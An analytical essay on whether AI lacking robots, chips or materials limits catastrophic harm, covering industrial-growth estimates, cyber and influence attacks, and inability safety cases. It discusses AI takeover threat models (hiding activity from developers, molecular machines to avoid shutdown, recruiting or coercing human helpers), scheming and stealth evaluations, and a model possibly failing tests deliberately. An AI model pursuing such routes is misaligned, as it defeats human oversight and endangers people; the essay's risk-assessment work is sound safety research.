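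AI systems could stop needing human expertise long before they stop needing human physical labour. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever physical tasks an AI gives them. Lee thinks this would become possible at least a decade before robots could replace people affordably, though he hopes nobody would put up with it.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people AI systems would eventually need. Cotra guesses that they now depend on tens of millions, and Lee accepts that estimate. She thinks that millions of robots might one day need only a few thousand human helpers. Lee expects the number to stay far higher because the tasks left to people are scattered around the world. For example, if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile.

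A rough calculation supports him. If an AI population depended on 100,000 mines, power stations, factories and depots, and each needed one person on site around the clock, it would need about 400,000 shift workers, even if each was idle most of the day. To need only a few thousand, the AIs would have to concentrate their industry at fewer sites or have robots handle nearly all the unusual problems.

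The number of workers an AI needed would affect how hard it would be to get people to cooperate. An AI that needed 30 million workers would have to keep much of ordinary society running, while one that needed 1,000 might manage with bribes, threats or volunteers. Cotra would like somebody to measure how many people the AI industry needs at each stage and track the figure over time, which nobody seems to have done yet.

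### Three stages of industrial growth

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how AI could speed up physical production, starts with workers of this kind. In the first stage, AI directs human labour. Cameras and microphones let it watch each worker and give advice, and it also plans the work of whole factories. Forethought multiplies three gains:

- better individual workers, about 2 times
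- better-run organisations, about 3 times
- more manual workers, as people leave office jobs that AI has taken over, about 2 times

This comes to 12, which Forethought rounds to a tenfold rise in output. That is probably too high, because the second gain depends on the average firm catching up with the best, and some of the best firms' advantage comes from their machines and customers, which advice cannot supply. This stage also would not reduce AI's dependence on people, since it puts more of them to work. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how it might lead to the next stage, with an AI coaching unskilled workers by phone as they convert car factories to make robots.

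In the second stage, robots and automated factories make more of themselves. The world's stock of robots most recently doubled in six years. Forethought estimates that the stock could double in about a year with today's machinery and plenty of AI to run it. One of its two methods starts from American manufacturing, which has about $2 of buildings and equipment for every dollar of value it adds in a year. At that rate, factories could reproduce their own value in two years, and faster if they ran day and night under better management.

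The other method is to calculate how long a robot would take to pay for itself. A robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of six people who each earn $40,000 a year earns back its cost in five months. Building new factories from scratch and at speed raises the cost, so Forethought lengthens this to between one and two years, then shortens it again to allow for cheaper labour. The estimate is rough, since the main text gives about a year and the appendix ends with "a few years".

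Doublings could then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. From the record of other industries, Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it doubles after every three, and the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take

3 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.25 + 0.125 = 5.4 years

rather than ten. The last one takes about six weeks, though, much less time than anybody now needs to build a factory.

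Forethought's third stage relies on very small machines, which could copy themselves in days or weeks. Forethought bases this limit on fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, and rats, which can do so in about six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that duckweed plants can double their mass in under two days. These organisms show that fast copying is physically possible, but none of them can make a computer chip. Forethought also worries that fruit flies may be too simple and weak to be a good model for machines that must rebuild a whole economy.

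### What the input-output tables add

Binder, who works at Coefficient Giving, estimates how quickly a fully automated economy could copy itself. He uses the 2017 US input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The tables might show, for example, how much electricity and ore go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables list each industry's machines and buildings. Binder assumes that AI can do everything human workers do, that robots and chips replace those workers at a plausible price, and that production methods stay the same.

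Let *x* be the list of all industries' yearly outputs. If everything grows at the rate *g* and nobody consumes anything, then

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

The first term on the right, *Ax*, is what the industries use up in production. *Dx* replaces equipment that wears out, and *gKx* is the new equipment that growth requires. Binder looks for the mix of industries that allows the largest *g*.

Suppose there is only one industry, and a dollar of its yearly output uses up 40 cents of materials and 10 cents of equipment, and requires 90 cents' worth of equipment in all. That leaves 50 cents to invest, so *g* = 0.5 / 0.9, or 0.56 a year, and output doubles in 0.69 / 0.56 = 1.2 years. These invented numbers give the same growth rate as Binder's central estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* for factories that keep their present working hours. If the factories worked much longer hours,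 the rate would be 0.79 and output would double in about ten and a half months.

Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. One that gave up fossil fuels would take nearly two years at today's costs. Mining matters relatively little, because it makes up only about 1% of output.

Today's economy could not grow this fast immediately, because it makes too few of the machines that make other machines. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder calculates that the output of power companies and other utilities would take about 4.3 years to double after full automation, and another 1.9 years to double again. The number of robots would reach tens of millions within a few years.

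Binder and Forethought both estimate roughly a year per doubling, but their estimates are not independent. Forethought credits Binder with suggesting one of its methods, and both calculations assume that AI and robots can already do all the work. The calculations therefore estimate how quickly dependence on people could end after that point, whereas Lee's doubts are mostly about when that point will come.

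Even then, chips might slow growth. In comments on *Part 1*, one reader argues that production of the most advanced chips is so complex and slow to expand that more money may not help. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the equipment such an economy needs. Another commenter suggests using older kinds of chip, which are easier to make in quantity. These would run less AI per watt but might be good enough for controlling machines.

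Binder does not think tasks that machines cannot do would limit growth much. If people are still needed for one task in 20, everyone released from the other 19 can do it, so production can grow twentyfold before it runs short of workers. But this larger economy would still need people for that task, and would stop if they all died. Robots could therefore make an AI system very rich and well armed while it still had a reason to keep people alive.

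### Would molecular machines be a shortcut?

All these estimates assume ordinary robots and factories. Cotra thinks AI might skip them by designing microscopic machines that build things, including copies of themselves, out of common elements. Bacteria already copy themselves this way, so we know it is possible, and an AI would only have to work out how to make something similar that also did useful work.

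Molecular machines would appeal most to an AI that wants to avoid notice. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that people would see a conventional robot economy being built and could attack it before it was finished. Building it might take around a year, by the post's guess. Molecular machines could multiply within days, in a small space and without human help. If they could also compute, the AI would no longer need large data centres that people can find and disconnect.

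Many people doubt this. Nobody has built a general-purpose machine of this kind, and a bacterium that could build power stations would be very different from one that only makes more bacteria. Persuasion's *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* argues that new products have always come from trial and error, and that no intelligence could simulate the behaviour of material objects well enough to avoid this. The objection is weak against Binder, who assumes no new inventions, but much stronger against a technology that consists entirely of them. However, experiments on microscopic things can be quick and cheap, and an AI could run many at once. Lee thinks that clever enough AI would probably work something out, but that it might take decades.

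Sceptics sometimes underestimate the chance of both superintelligence and molecular machines by multiplying a low probability for each. The two are not independent, because a superintelligence would be much more likely than people to invent the machines. Cotra does not think anyone can show that the chance of both is very low.

Even this route would begin in a laboratory. Cotra imagines AI systems in a data centre directing people and robots to do the research. Until the machines could reproduce without help, the AI would need someone to handle its samples and repair its equipment, as well as electricity from the public grid.

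## Which harms need no infrastructure of the actor's own?

An actor needs no infrastructure of its own for harms it can cause through systems that other people have built, connected and kept running. Someone could shut down a port by getting into its computers, without needing ships to blockade it. They could also spread a lie through existing newspapers or pay an existing workforce to do a job. Lacking infrastructure therefore does little to limit these harms. The actor only needs access, which depends mostly on how well other people guard these systems.

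### One student and one military agency

In November 1988 a program began copying itself across the internet, which then had about 60,000 computers. According to Purdue cyberTAP's *Do you know what the Morris worm is?* (2024), Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, wrote the program, and it infected about 6,000 of those computers.

That figure is often repeated but poorly supported. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US Congress's audit office, explains that nobody made an official count. Staff at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that the worm had infected 10% of their machines, and someone apparently applied that share to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who questioned users online thought 1,000 to 3,000 infected machines was more accurate, and put the cost at $100,000 to $10 million.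 Most sites removed the worm within two days. It destroyed no files, so the main loss was working time, but experts told GAO that a few changes could have made it far more harmful.

The NotPetya malware, released in June 2017, was meant to be destructive. Fortune (2018) reported that Britain and the United States blamed Russia, which denied responsibility and pointed out that the malware had also infected Russian computers. *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021) describes how Russian military hackers broke into a small Ukrainian software firm whose tax program ran in about a million businesses, 80% of the country's total, and sent them the malware through the program's ordinary updates. The hackers' main tools also came from elsewhere, one from a leak at the US National Security Agency and the other from a French programmer who had written it to demonstrate a weakness in Windows.

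Steinberg and colleagues cite a White House assessment that the attack cost $10 billion. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) provide a partial check on this number in *Pirates without Borders*. They list the losses that eight large companies reported, which add up to about $1.8 billion, and estimate that those companies' customers lost another $7.3 billion, mostly where a customer had few other suppliers. The total of $9.1 billion is close to the White House figure partly by luck, since none of the eight companies is in Ukraine, the country that suffered most, and the two totals may not count the same kinds of loss.

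NotPetya cost at least a thousand times as much as the Morris worm. Its makers had more skill than the student who wrote the Morris worm and intended more damage, but they also had much more to attack. The internet connected researchers in 1988, but by 2017 a computer failure could also stop cranes, vaccine factories and parcel depots.

An attacker may in future need even less infrastructure of its own. Clark reports in *Import AI 467* that in 2026 researchers built a prototype AI program that spreads by itself and runs on the computers it infects.

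### Finding, exploiting and fixing flaws

Much unauthorised access begins with a flaw in software, and finding such flaws has largely stopped being a bottleneck. Loupia (2026) reports in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* that the bodies that number these flaws recorded more than 100,000 new ones between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck, which supplied the count, believes that researchers found most of them with the help of AI. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that language models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

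Attackers use few of the flaws that researchers find. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts 495 flaws whose first confirmed attack came in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number recorded in the same months. The share was 2.7% in late 2023, and it may rise again because attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its publication. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws that AI helped to find, a share no higher than for other flaws.

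The number of exploited flaws is still rising, however, even as their share of recorded flaws falls. By Garrity's count, exploited flaws rose 10% on the previous six months, while recorded ones rose 45%. Other firms count differently but also find that exploited flaws are increasing more slowly than recorded ones. Researchers at the technology company Cisco found that recorded flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited ones rose 37%, according to Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. Google's analysts counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. The monthly rate therefore rose by about two thirds.

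It would be a mistake to read the 1.4% as proof that exploiting flaws is hard. Attackers may simply not need more of them. In May 2017, a month before NotPetya, an attack called WannaCry used the same flaw in Windows and caused about $4 billion of damage. One flaw therefore contributed to losses of some $14 billion. For the defender, a small share can also add up. If we treat 1.4% as the chance that attackers somewhere will use a given flaw, and the flaws as independent, then an organisation that leaves 50 of them open has a chance of

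1 − 0.986⁵⁰, or about 51%

that attackers will use at least one, though not necessarily against that organisation.

Attackers are also exploiting flaws sooner. Garrity finds that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in early 2026. Google has reported the first case in which it believes an attacker used AI to develop a way to exploit a flaw unknown to the software's makers. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google may have prevented that.

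The worst shortage is of people to check and fix the software flaws that AI finds. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, in which it and partner organisations use one of Anthropic's strongest models to search important software for flaws. By early November the project's public list had reached 37,966 findings, with 217 marked as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Since September, nearly 12,000 findings had been added and 15 more marked as fixed.

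Those numbers make repair look slower than it is. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the list leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products. Many of the findings had also not yet reached anyone who could fix them. In October Anthropic reported that its staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. But 217 is under 4% even of those 6,000. When a scanner sends its findings straight to a program's maintainers, the maintainers have to check them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

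A company with enough staff can deal with flaws faster. Microsoft dealt with about 100 a month before June 2026. In October it dealt with 1,415, only one of which attackers had already used. But a fix protects only those who install it. Microsoft had released one for newer versions of Windows before the NotPetya attack, but millions of computers still lacked it. Staff at the Danish shipping company Maersk, which lost up to $300 million, had planned and budgeted for a safer network. A better scanner would not have helped get it built, because the company never went ahead with the project, which did not count towards the pay of the executives responsible.

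### Borrowing an audience

It is much easier to spread propaganda to an existing outlet's readers than to attract readers to a new outlet. On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns that combined ChatGPT with older methods. The news site The Record described both campaigns in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

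The Russian operators ran a front organisation in Latin America that posed as a research centre. Its local staff apparently did not know who they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets. They also posted AI-written comments on social media, which seem to have attracted little attention.

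The comments did poorly even though a language model can produce any number of them, which suggests that writing was not the bottleneck. The material that spread had a source with some standing, such as an outlet's name or an apparently genuine research centre. AI made the text easier to produce but did not supply a reputation, and the Russian operators still hired people to staff their front.

OpenAI could describe only the campaigns it caught, and those may be the clumsier ones. An official denial shows that a claim spread, but not that anyone believed it. The evidence is therefore stronger on what the operators needed than on how much harm they did.

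### Hiring hands instead of building them

The staff in Latin America did a job that robots could not have done. An actor without robots can also hire people for physical work, much as AI might direct factory workers through earpieces. People already have vehicles, identity papers and sometimes keys to the building. Robots would have to be built, and they would look out of place in most of the locations where the actor might need them.

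Lack of money limits large projects much more than small ones. A few errands would cost very little, but a thousand workers at $40,000 a year cost $40 million, which is a small sum for a government but a large one for a program with no legal identity. An AI system might earn money online or steal it, but it would need a way to hold and spend it, and banks check who their customers are.

An actor can persuade volunteers to help instead of paying wages, but volunteers who believe in a false cause may leave when they learn the truth. Hired workers are easier to replace, but they want some assurance that they will be paid, and the employer needs to know that they have done the work properly, which is hard to judge from a distance. A respectable-looking company, like the Russian front, solves much of this problem because most people do not investigate an employer who pays on time.

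The risk of exposure puts a ceiling on the number of helpers who know enough to report a plan. Suppose each of *n* helpers contributes equally, and each has an independent chance *p* of reporting the plan and so ending it. The expected result is then proportional to

*n* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ

which is highest when *n* is about 1/*p*. If *p* is 2%, the best number is about 50, and even then the plan stays secret only 36% of the time. Beyond 50, each extra pair of hands costs more in risk than it adds in work. If *p* is only 0.1%, the ceiling rises to about 1,000. A plan that needed 10,000 such helpers would stay secret about once in 22,000 attempts, so hired accomplices are no substitute for an army of robots.

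The ceiling does not apply to people who see nothing worth reporting. A driver who delivers a sealed crate or a clerk who books a shipment is doing ordinary work, and a plan can use thousands of them. Others, such as a bank, a supplier or the company that runs the AI, may still notice the pattern. The influence operators gave OpenAI a chance to observe them by using ChatGPT. A developer would have the same chance to observe an AI system acting on its own, unless the system could hide its activity or run somewhere else.

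Helpers' jobs matter far more than their number. One employee who can approve a payment or unlock a control room may be more useful to an actor than a thousand labourers. Controlling people also takes far fewer resources than killing them, so an AI system with enough paid or persuaded officials might govern through them for years before it needed any robots.

### How fast, how bad and how permanent

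Harms that need only access tend to spread faster than those that need physical production, and people can usually repair more of the damage.

| Harm | What the actor had to supply | Scale | Duration | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | one program | 1,000 to 6,000 computers, up to $10 million | about two days at most sites | yes |
| NotPetya | one program, partly from other people's code | about $10 billion | nearly two months for full recovery at Maersk | mostly, where backups survived |
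| Influence campaigns of 2026 | text, false identities, a front organisation | some claims drew official denials; effect on opinion unknown | unknown | partly, if corrections reach the same readers |
| Aum Shinrikyo's subway attack | a chemical weapon | more than a dozen dead, thousands injured | permanent for the dead | no |
| RAND's climate scenario | hundreds of millions of tonnes of gases | everyone | hundreds or thousands of years | probably not |

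Maersk's recovery shows how much reversing a harm can depend on luck. About 150 servers controlled access to its network, and each held a copy of the data needed to restore the others. This protected against separate breakdowns but not against one program wiping them all at once. The only copy that survived was in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the office. The connection there was too slow to send the data, so one employee carried it to Nigeria and another flew it to Britain. The company then rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days.

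In the meantime it took bookings by WhatsApp and kept records on paper, and it lost only about 20% of its shipping volume. The program could not stop staff from doing the work by hand. A company that had automated those jobs and let the staff go would have had to wait until its computers were restored.

Damage is also harder to reverse if the computers control something physical. Russia had attacked Ukraine's power grid through the grid's computers before NotPetya. Engineers can restore electricity in hours if the equipment still works, but if an attack destroys it, they have to wait for factories to make replacements, and people who depend on the power may die. An actor that gained control of existing weapons could kill on a large scale without making any of its own. The table's pattern therefore comes from the targets as much as the method, since deaths can't be reversed the way lost files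 can be restored from copies.

Attacks that use other people's systems are also hard to confine to their targets. NotPetya spread to the Russian state companies Rosneft and Gazprom, which its makers had good reason to spare. An AI system that attacked the grid might cut off its own electricity. Such side effects matter more to an agent trying to build something than to someone who only wants disruption. A paperclip maximiser would gain nothing from wiping a shipping company's computers, and might lose its steel deliveries. It would do better to use the same access to take money or computing time without the owners noticing.

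## How should a risk assessment count missing means?

A risk assessment should count a missing means as an obstacle only to the plans that need it, and only while there is good evidence that the actor cannot get it. A shortage of chips may disappear within a few years, while a shortage of plutonium could last for decades. An AI system that fails a task in testing may succeed once a company connects it to other software.

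### Four separate estimates

To estimate how likely a system is to cause some harm, an assessor has to judge four things:

- whether it would try
- whether it would have access to what the plan needs, such as accounts, equipment or helpers
- whether it could carry out the plan with that access
- whether people or safeguards would stop it

The chance of harm is the product of the four probabilities, if the assessor estimates each on the assumption that the plan has got that far. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the system tries, a 50% chance that it then has access, a 20% chance that it is then able to do the harm, and a 30% chance that nobody stops it. The chance of harm is

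0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.3%

A system that lacks means gets lower estimates for access and ability, which change for different reasons. Ability changes mostly when a developer trains a new model or somebody writes better software around an old one. Access changes when an owner gives the system a password or fails to protect one. Testing a model on an isolated computer gives some evidence of its ability, but not of the access it will have later.

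The importance of these two estimates depends on who might do the harm. If one person in ten million wants to kill on a large scale, a service with a billion users has about 100 such users, so the assessor should assume that somebody will try. It is much harder to tell whether an AI system would try on its own, because it could hide a harmful goal.

### Pathways and barriers

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how a catastrophe could begin and the steps that could follow. An AI system might pursue the wrong objective, a person might misuse a system, an organisation might manage one badly, or competitors might deploy systems too hastily. In the pathway that follows, the system has serious effects in the world, the effects spread, people fail to intervene, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and the survivors fail to recover. A barrier is anything that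 could prevent one of these steps, and each step needs its own evidence.

For a system that acts on its own, they divide its means into five parts:

- capability, or what it can do
- autonomy, or how much it does without a person's approval
- access to tools, services and people
- persistence, or how long it can keep a project going
- strategic competence, or how well it adapts when others resist

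They combine these in a score for the pathway,

score = *f*(*C*, *A*, *X*, *P*, *S*, *M*, *W*)

Here the first five letters stand for the five parts in order, *M* is how far the system's behaviour departs from what people intended, and *W* is how weak the safeguards are. Restricting access can lower the score without changing the model. For example, a system that can read a database but not write to it cannot alter the records itself, although people who trust its advice might alter them for it.

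Lacking one of the five parts does not by itself make a system safe. For example, a system with no persistence cannot run a long project, but it can help a person who is running one.

Sienicki and Sienicki do not specify the function *f*, a scale for any of its inputs, or a probability of catastrophe. An assessor can therefore use their scheme to find gaps in an argument, but not to decide whether a brilliant planner with no access is more dangerous than a mediocre one with plenty of access. They also warn against adding everything up, because a good total could hide one inadequate safeguard. For example, a bank with excellent locks might get a good total even if any clerk could approve any payment.

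Their accounting does help to show where missing means matter. They count three outcomes as existential: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a permanent loss of human control over the future. The chance of any of these is

*p* × (1 − *Q*) + *r*

where *p* is the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, *Q* is the chance of avoiding all three outcomes after it, and *r* is the chance of reaching one without any such catastrophe. For illustration, let *p* be 2%, *Q* 95% and *r* 0.4%. The total is 0.1% + 0.4% = 0.5%. If a lack of robots and materials halves *p*, the total falls only to 0.45%. People might hand over control gradually while continuing to do the physical work themselves, so the lack of robots would not prevent it. An assessor who considers only violent plans will give missing means too much credit.

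### The inability argument, step by step

A developer that doesn't know what its model would try to do can still argue that the model is safe because it could not cause the harm in question even if it tried. This is called an inability argument. It usually forms part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for railways and nuclear plants.

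In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues listed inability as one of four kinds of argument that developers could make for advanced AI. The others are that safeguards would control the system, that it is trustworthy, and that credible AI advisers vouch for it. Later that year Arthur Goemans and colleagues published a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. In outline, the developer has to:

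1. list the ways in which the model could lead to the harm
2. work out what the model would have to be able to do in each
3. choose tasks that stand in for those abilities and are safe to test
4. show that the model fails the tasks even when testers try hard to get the best out of it
5. argue that a model that fails them could not do the real thing

The last step works best if the test tasks are easier than the real ones. If someone cannot lift 50 kilograms, we can infer that they cannot lift 100, but not the reverse.

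Google DeepMind made an argument of this kind about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong and colleagues, 2025). The argument concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Phuong and colleagues argue that ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a misaligned AI under similar oversight would need to be as good at stealth as the best humans. It would also need situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and where it is running. The researchers gave the model five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and it did not do well enough on either set to worry them. Since a schemer would need both abilities, lacking either one would be enough to make the model safe.

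### When the setting supplies what the model lacks

Six outside reviewers then spent about a day a week for three months looking for weaknesses in this case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, praise its clarity and Google DeepMind's decision to publish it. Their main objection is that when a company uses a model, the instructions, stored notes and software tools it comes with may give it information and access that the argument assumes it would have to obtain for itself.

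The reviewers recommend that the developer test the whole system as people will use it, or else limit its claim to the model alone. They also think the developer should show that the model lacks both abilities, because either might be enough with the right help. That is much harder to show. Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that a model lacks stealth and 60% sure that it lacks situational awareness, and the two judgments are unrelated. The chance that it lacks at least one is

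1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 92%

but the chance that it lacks both is only 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%.

Barrett and colleagues also use two accidents to dispute the claim about human employees. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, people with permission to change an important system caused the damage without stealth when the usual checks failed.

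The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one, because the reviewers define severe harm as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, and Knight Capital's loss falls short of that. Accidents are also weak evidence of how often a deliberate saboteur would get past the same checks. But one accepted change at CrowdStrike was enough to cause severe harm, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that ordinary oversight prevents it.

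The reviewers found moderate support in the tests for the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks it was given, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack such stealth in real use. They also found no proof that the model had not failed deliberately. Some of their other criticisms, such as the absence of a full engineering analysis of hazards, may be harsh. The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had written it as research, so they judged it by the stricter standard.

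The objection is strongest for means that a company can easily give a model, such as knowledge and passwords, and much weaker for means that no software can supply, such as plutonium.

### What developers' thresholds count

The largest developers build their risk assessments around capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The main documents are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that a new version of OpenAI's framework was on the way.

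| Developer | Version | Example of a threshold | Missing means that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | AI can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon | scarce expertise |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1, April 2026 | AI helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale | whatever holds those people back in the scenarios considered |
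| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | AI can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance | none, since OpenAI assumes "the right tools and access" |

OpenAI's wording in the table comes from *Path to Astra*, which announced in September 2026 that the company's Astra model had met this threshold. OpenAI avoids the reviewers' objection by assuming access, so giving the model more tools cannot undermine the finding. But meeting the threshold does not by itself show how much harm the model could do with the access it actually has.

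Anthropic counts access in its threshold for misaligned AI, which applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for acting on their own and for subterfuge. Anthropic accepts that the safety argument may at first depend mainly on what the systems cannot do. Once the risk is harder to rule out, Anthropic expects developers to add monitoring, restrictions and evidence about how the systems tend to behave.

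Google DeepMind goes further and deems the risk from a model acceptable if it reaches none of the company's thresholds, because the model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. This is an inability argument for every such model. Two features of the current framework partly address the reviewers' objections, although Google DeepMind published it ten days before their paper. First, testers try to give a model the kind of supporting software and computing power it would probably have in use. Second, the framework has a lower threshold for stealth, which a model reaches if it can get around "basic oversight mechanisms", without having to match the best humans.

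None of the thresholds in the table explicitly accounts for physical obstacles such as a lack of materials, but Google DeepMind's accounts for them indirectly. If people who wanted a weapon could not get the materials, advice from a model would add little to the expected harm. An unchanged model could therefore cross the threshold later, for example if suppliers stopped checking their customers, and an assessor who tested only the model would miss the change.

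The thresholds are also poorly suited to judging when AI systems could do without people. Anthropic lists robotics and energy among the fields in which automated research could threaten international security, but for now it evaluates only research on AI itself. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Even a severe danger would not qualify if nobody could measure it yet.

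The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed. Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Since February 2026, the company has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

### How a shortage of chips wears off

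A shortage can protect people temporarily. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability about sixfold a year. Suppose that training a dangerous model now takes 10,000 chips for a few months and this rate continues.

| Years from now | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1,667 |
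| 2 | 278 |
| 3 | 46 |
| 4 | 8 |

An actor with 100 chips could train the model after about two years and seven months. At a threefold rate, the wait would be a little over four years, so even a large error in the estimate would only delay the problem.

This estimate covers training, not how fast the cost of running a model falls. We also can't apply it to the billions of chips that a virtual world for everyone might need, since most of them would be simulating minds rather than training models. It may overstate what a small actor can do, because the best algorithms are often trade secrets, though an actor that steals a trained model doesn't need to train one.

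Laws that use computing as a measure of danger also become weaker as the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls. California's law on frontier AI, one of the laws that OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is designed to meet, covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. If the computing needed falls sixfold a year, a developer could match a model just over the limit a year later with about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, and the law would not cover the new model.

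The sixfold fall applies to a fixed level of capability. A shortage of chips may therefore delay an actor much longer if it wants to surpass existing models than if it only wants to match them.

### Obstacles that last longer

Better algorithms do little to reduce the amount of plutonium a bomb needs, or the hundreds of millions of tonnes of gas needed in RAND's climate scenario. Cells also take time to grow, as concrete does to set. Robots could eventually shorten construction, but somebody would have to build them first.

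Practical skill falls in between. Better advice would have prevented some of the failures in the 2025 laboratory trial, but many beginners with a correct plan still could not carry it out. Guarded access is the least predictable obstacle. It can last for decades if the guards do their job, or disappear in a day if one of them makes a mistake. People can also strengthen it.

An assessor should therefore estimate each obstacle separately and record when it is expected to disappear. Suppose an actor has a 1% chance of getting enough chips and, independently, a 2% chance of getting a guarded material. The chance of getting both is 1 in 5,000. If chips become so cheap that anyone can get enough, it rises to 1 in 50, a hundredfold increase, although the material is as well guarded as before. Someone who had recorded only the original combined chance would not know that one of the two obstacles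 was about to disappear, or that only the guards on the material would remain.

### What to track, and how often to check

A few measurements would give early warning that an inability finding is going out of date.

| Indicator | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Computing needed to train a model to a fixed level | it comes within reach of many more actors |
| Hands-on trials with current models, for beginners and trained people | more participants finish whole projects, not just single steps |
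| Access that companies give to AI agents | more agents can spend money, change software or run equipment without approval |
| Controls on scarce materials | more suppliers fill test orders that they should refuse |
| People on whom the AI industry depends | the number falls, especially in repair work |
| Monitoring | staff catch fewer of the harmful actions that testers plant |

How long a finding lasts depends on its safety margin. Suppose a developer would need three times its present effective computing, meaning computing adjusted for better algorithms, to reach a dangerous level. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and the developer also doubles its computing, effective computing grows twelvefold a year. The margin lasts

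ln 3 / ln 12 = 0.44 years, or about five months

If it takes two months to run new tests and install safeguards, the developer has to start again after about three.

The developers' own timetables are about this long. Google DeepMind expected its 2025 safety case to cover immediate successors to the model for four months. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and promises a separate analysis within 30 days if it finds that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed. At twelvefold annual growth, a finding needs a safety margin of about 2.3 times to hold for four months and about 3.5 times to hold for six.

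Nobody can measure these margins precisely, because test scores do not convert neatly into computing power. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on August 18, 2026, that Astra "may meet" its critical threshold for cyberattacks. Two weeks later, after more evidence and tests, it concluded that the model did. A developer should therefore leave room for mistakes in its tests as well as for progress.

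Scheduled reviews are not enough, because a model's circumstances can change between them. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers reassess a safety case whenever they update the model, see a jump in its abilities, use it for something new or learn of a new threat. If a company lets an agent pay invoices that a person used to approve, any finding that relied on that approval no longer holds from that day. A finding that relies on a lack of plutonium can wait for a yearly check, as long as someone reports any theft at once.
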